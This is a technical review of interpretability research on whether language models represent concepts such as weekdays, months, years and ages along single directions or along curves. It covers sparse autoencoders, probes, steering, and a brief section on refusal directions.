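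Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined which directions autoencoders use for curves. In the ideal case, called capture, a small fixed group of features spans the curve's subspace and represents every point on it. In tiling, each feature covers only one stretch of the curve. They trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a fragmented mixture they call dilution, in which many overlapping features share a curve. Reconstructions kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. Most autoencoders had some features for the last digit of a calendar year, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade.

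Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat geometric objects, not single directions, as the basic units of interpretation. Steering with one autoencoder feature often fails, and they suggest this is because it pushes the activation off the curve. A defender of the linear view could argue that the network may have separate features for digits, decades and weekdays, and that the curve is only the pattern these features form together.

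The autoencoders cannot settle this, because their training rewards sparse directions whether or not the network uses them. Bhalla and colleagues showed this with artificial data made from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The autoencoders captured the shapes well only when they were allowed about the right number of active features, and otherwise split them into fragments. When an autoencoder finds fragments in a language model, this is therefore weak evidence that the model itself stores fragments.

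### Refusal and the case for single directions

The best evidence that single directions encode concepts comes from behaviours those directions control. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that, in each chat model tested, a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Later tests qualify this result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had a distinct direction, and related kinds had more similar directions. However, steering along any of them produced about the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper proposes that all the kinds share a core of features, while features specific to each kind shape the style of the refusal. One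 direction is therefore enough to control whether the model refuses, but it does not describe everything the model encodes about refusal.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of language model safety across languages, summarises a further challenge by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found that a whole cone of directions can mediate refusal. Such a cone consists of all the positive mixtures of a few directions, so a straight line between two points in it stays inside. This would explain why straight steering works for refusal even if the model uses several dimensions.

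Refusal also can't be used to test the argument from skipped values, because if the only outcomes are refusing and complying, a straight line has no intermediate value to skip. A push along one direction may move the activation from one basin to another, whatever their shapes. Successful steering is strong evidence that a linear change can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the model encodes it.

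Linear probes have a similar limitation. A linear probe estimates a value from a weighted sum of an activation's entries, and researchers have used them to recover latitudes, longitudes and historical dates from language models. But a probe can also recover a value encoded along a curve. If ages lie in order along a semicircle, the horizontal coordinate changes in one direction from the youngest to the oldest, and a probe can compute that coordinate as a weighted sum.

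### Circles that models use

The strongest evidence for curved encoding comes from experiments that change a position on a curve and observe the effect on a model's answer. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly, and Llama answered 143.

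The researchers then found a circle within the five main directions of variation in the activations at the starting day's token. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything else to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they placed the activation at other points in the plane, inside and outside the circle, the angle determined the model's answer. A single direction with Monday at one end and Sunday at the other would not produce this pattern.

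GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, so having a circle is not enough for a model to answer these questions reliably.

Modell and colleagues offer a reason why a network might represent even a non-cyclic concept along a curve. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums. If an activation stores a number z along one direction, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z. If it stores z and z² along two directions, the values lie on a parabola, and the weighted sum 6z − z² is highest at z = 3. The curve thus lets a single neuron in the next layer respond most to a middle value.

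They also connect path length to differences in meaning. Suppose the vectors for two nearby values of a concept, a distance d apart, have cosine similarity g(d²), where g is smooth and falls as d grows. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, which for small d is about −2g′(0)d². Every small step along the curve is then √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for the whole path, so length along the curve is proportional to the difference in the concept.

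The evidence for this is mixed. In GPT-2, the twentieth-century years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but the distances along it were not proportional to the number of years. The correlation reached 0.99 after the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, although a model might plausibly separate recent years more finely. Scaling every vector to length 1 also puts the points on a sphere, which contains no straight segments, so some curvature would appear for any concept.

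Curved structure can have more than one dimension. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested open models with around 100 billion weights and recovered a map of the night sky from the activations of most of them. The median error for objects left out of the fitting was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. They also checked that a related flat map did not account for the result. This is good evidence that the models contain the information in spherical form, though a sphere still fits in a flat three-dimensional subspace.

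### Curvature from the statistics of text

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such curves from how often words occur near each other. It starts with word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The products of these vectors approximate a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts.

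For months, the entries in this table depend mainly on the time between the two months. December is as close to January as January is to February, and no arrangement of the months along one direction can reproduce this. Karkada and colleagues prove that, given this symmetry, the main directions of variation are waves. The two largest are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. Together they form a circle, to which faster waves add smaller ripples.

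*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) obtained the month circle from counts in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The waves that complete two cycles per year had 44 per cent as much variance as those that complete one, so the loop is far from flat. Modell and colleagues observed the same in a language model.

Sequences that do not repeat also have to bend. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two years. Suppose it falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every ten years. If every word's vector has length 1, the squared distance between two years d apart is

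2(1 − e^(−d/10))

This gives 1.26 for ten years and 1.73 for twenty. On a straight line, doubling the gap would quadruple the squared distance.

Under the same formula, path length depends on the size of the steps used to measure it. Over a span of 100 years, the detour ratio is about 8 with one step per decade and about 31 with one step per year. With smaller and smaller steps it would grow without limit, which contradicts the smoothness that Modell and colleagues assume. The length approaches a finite limit if the embedding keeps only the slower waves. A measured ratio may therefore depend on how many values of the concept a researcher samples and how many dimensions she keeps.

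Karkada and colleagues deleted all the entries that paired one month with another and still recovered the months in a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information, because each occurs more often with some months than with others.

The theory's predictions also match the activations of large language models, which is strong evidence that the curves are not artefacts of fitting but weaker evidence that models compute with them. Word embeddings contain these curves without any layers or non-linear functions, so a language model could learn a circle from its training text without using it.

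### A useful approximation or part of the model

Wurgaft and colleagues call the fitted curve a core object in the model's representation, and Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents curved geometry as mirroring the world's conceptual structure. But Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation can make steering smoother, not that a true smooth manifold exists in the model. Their data for each task consist of a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each, which form clusters rather than a continuous curve. Bhalla and colleagues, who work in Goodfire's programme, likewise describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

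In the modest view, the curve summarises where the averages lie, as a trend line would, and may predict the effect of steering, but the stretches between the averages need not correspond to anything the model uses. *Spokes, not a Ring* tested the stretches between weekday averages, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

When the researchers moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28 the change was smoother. They also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to small changes at layer 2 and found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, extending inwards and outwards like spokes. This is consistent with seven separate states, but non-linear layers can also turn an even encoding into steps, as the temperature example shows.

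Three other tests avoid that difficulty:

- **Time of day.** Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves the activation towards Tuesday and took this as a sign of continuous time. In the new tests, clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute, but an equally large change off the circle shifted it by one to two hours.
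- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" did not put the activation between the two days. It stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even.
- **Ordinary text.** In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

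These results make it unlikely that the arcs between weekdays represent time or uncertainty in this model. They do not count against the circular arrangement itself or the evidence that models use it for arithmetic. They also do not favour the view that weekdays are encoded along a single direction, since seven spokes at different angles need at least two dimensions.

### Where the views predict different results

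Weekdays have only seven values, so one would expect separate states, as the researchers acknowledge. A concept with many ordered values, such as age, allows a clearer comparison. The table gives the predictions of three simple views, none of which depends on how the upper layers respond. Unrelated states are clusters that are all equally far apart.

| Measurement | One direction | Smooth curve | Unrelated states |
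|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the activations for 20 and 40 | Same as the activation for 30 | Off the curve | No closer to 30 than to 70 |
| Straight-line distance from age 20 | Proportional to the difference in age | Not proportional, except over short gaps | The same for every age |
| Line or curve fitted without age 30 | Passes through 30 | Passes close to 30 | Misses 30 |

Existing results count against the idea that ages are encoded along a single direction at layer 28. If the ages lay on a straight line, distance along the fitted curve would equal straight-line distance, and both would predict distance in behaviour equally well. Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight-line distance predicted it far less well than distance along the curve. However, a curve drawn through unrelated states in numerical order would produce a similar contrast. To test whether the states are unrelated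 or lie on a shared curve, a researcher could fit the curve without some ages and check whether it still passes near them.

Even a curve that passes this test might have no meaningful points between whole-number ages. Colour and temperature are better for testing whether an encoding is continuous, because text can describe values between any two named ones. Bhalla and colleagues report that steering between the average activations for such concepts changes the output smoothly. Nobody has yet applied the tests from *Spokes, not a Ring* to these concepts, and the paper leaves colour to future work.
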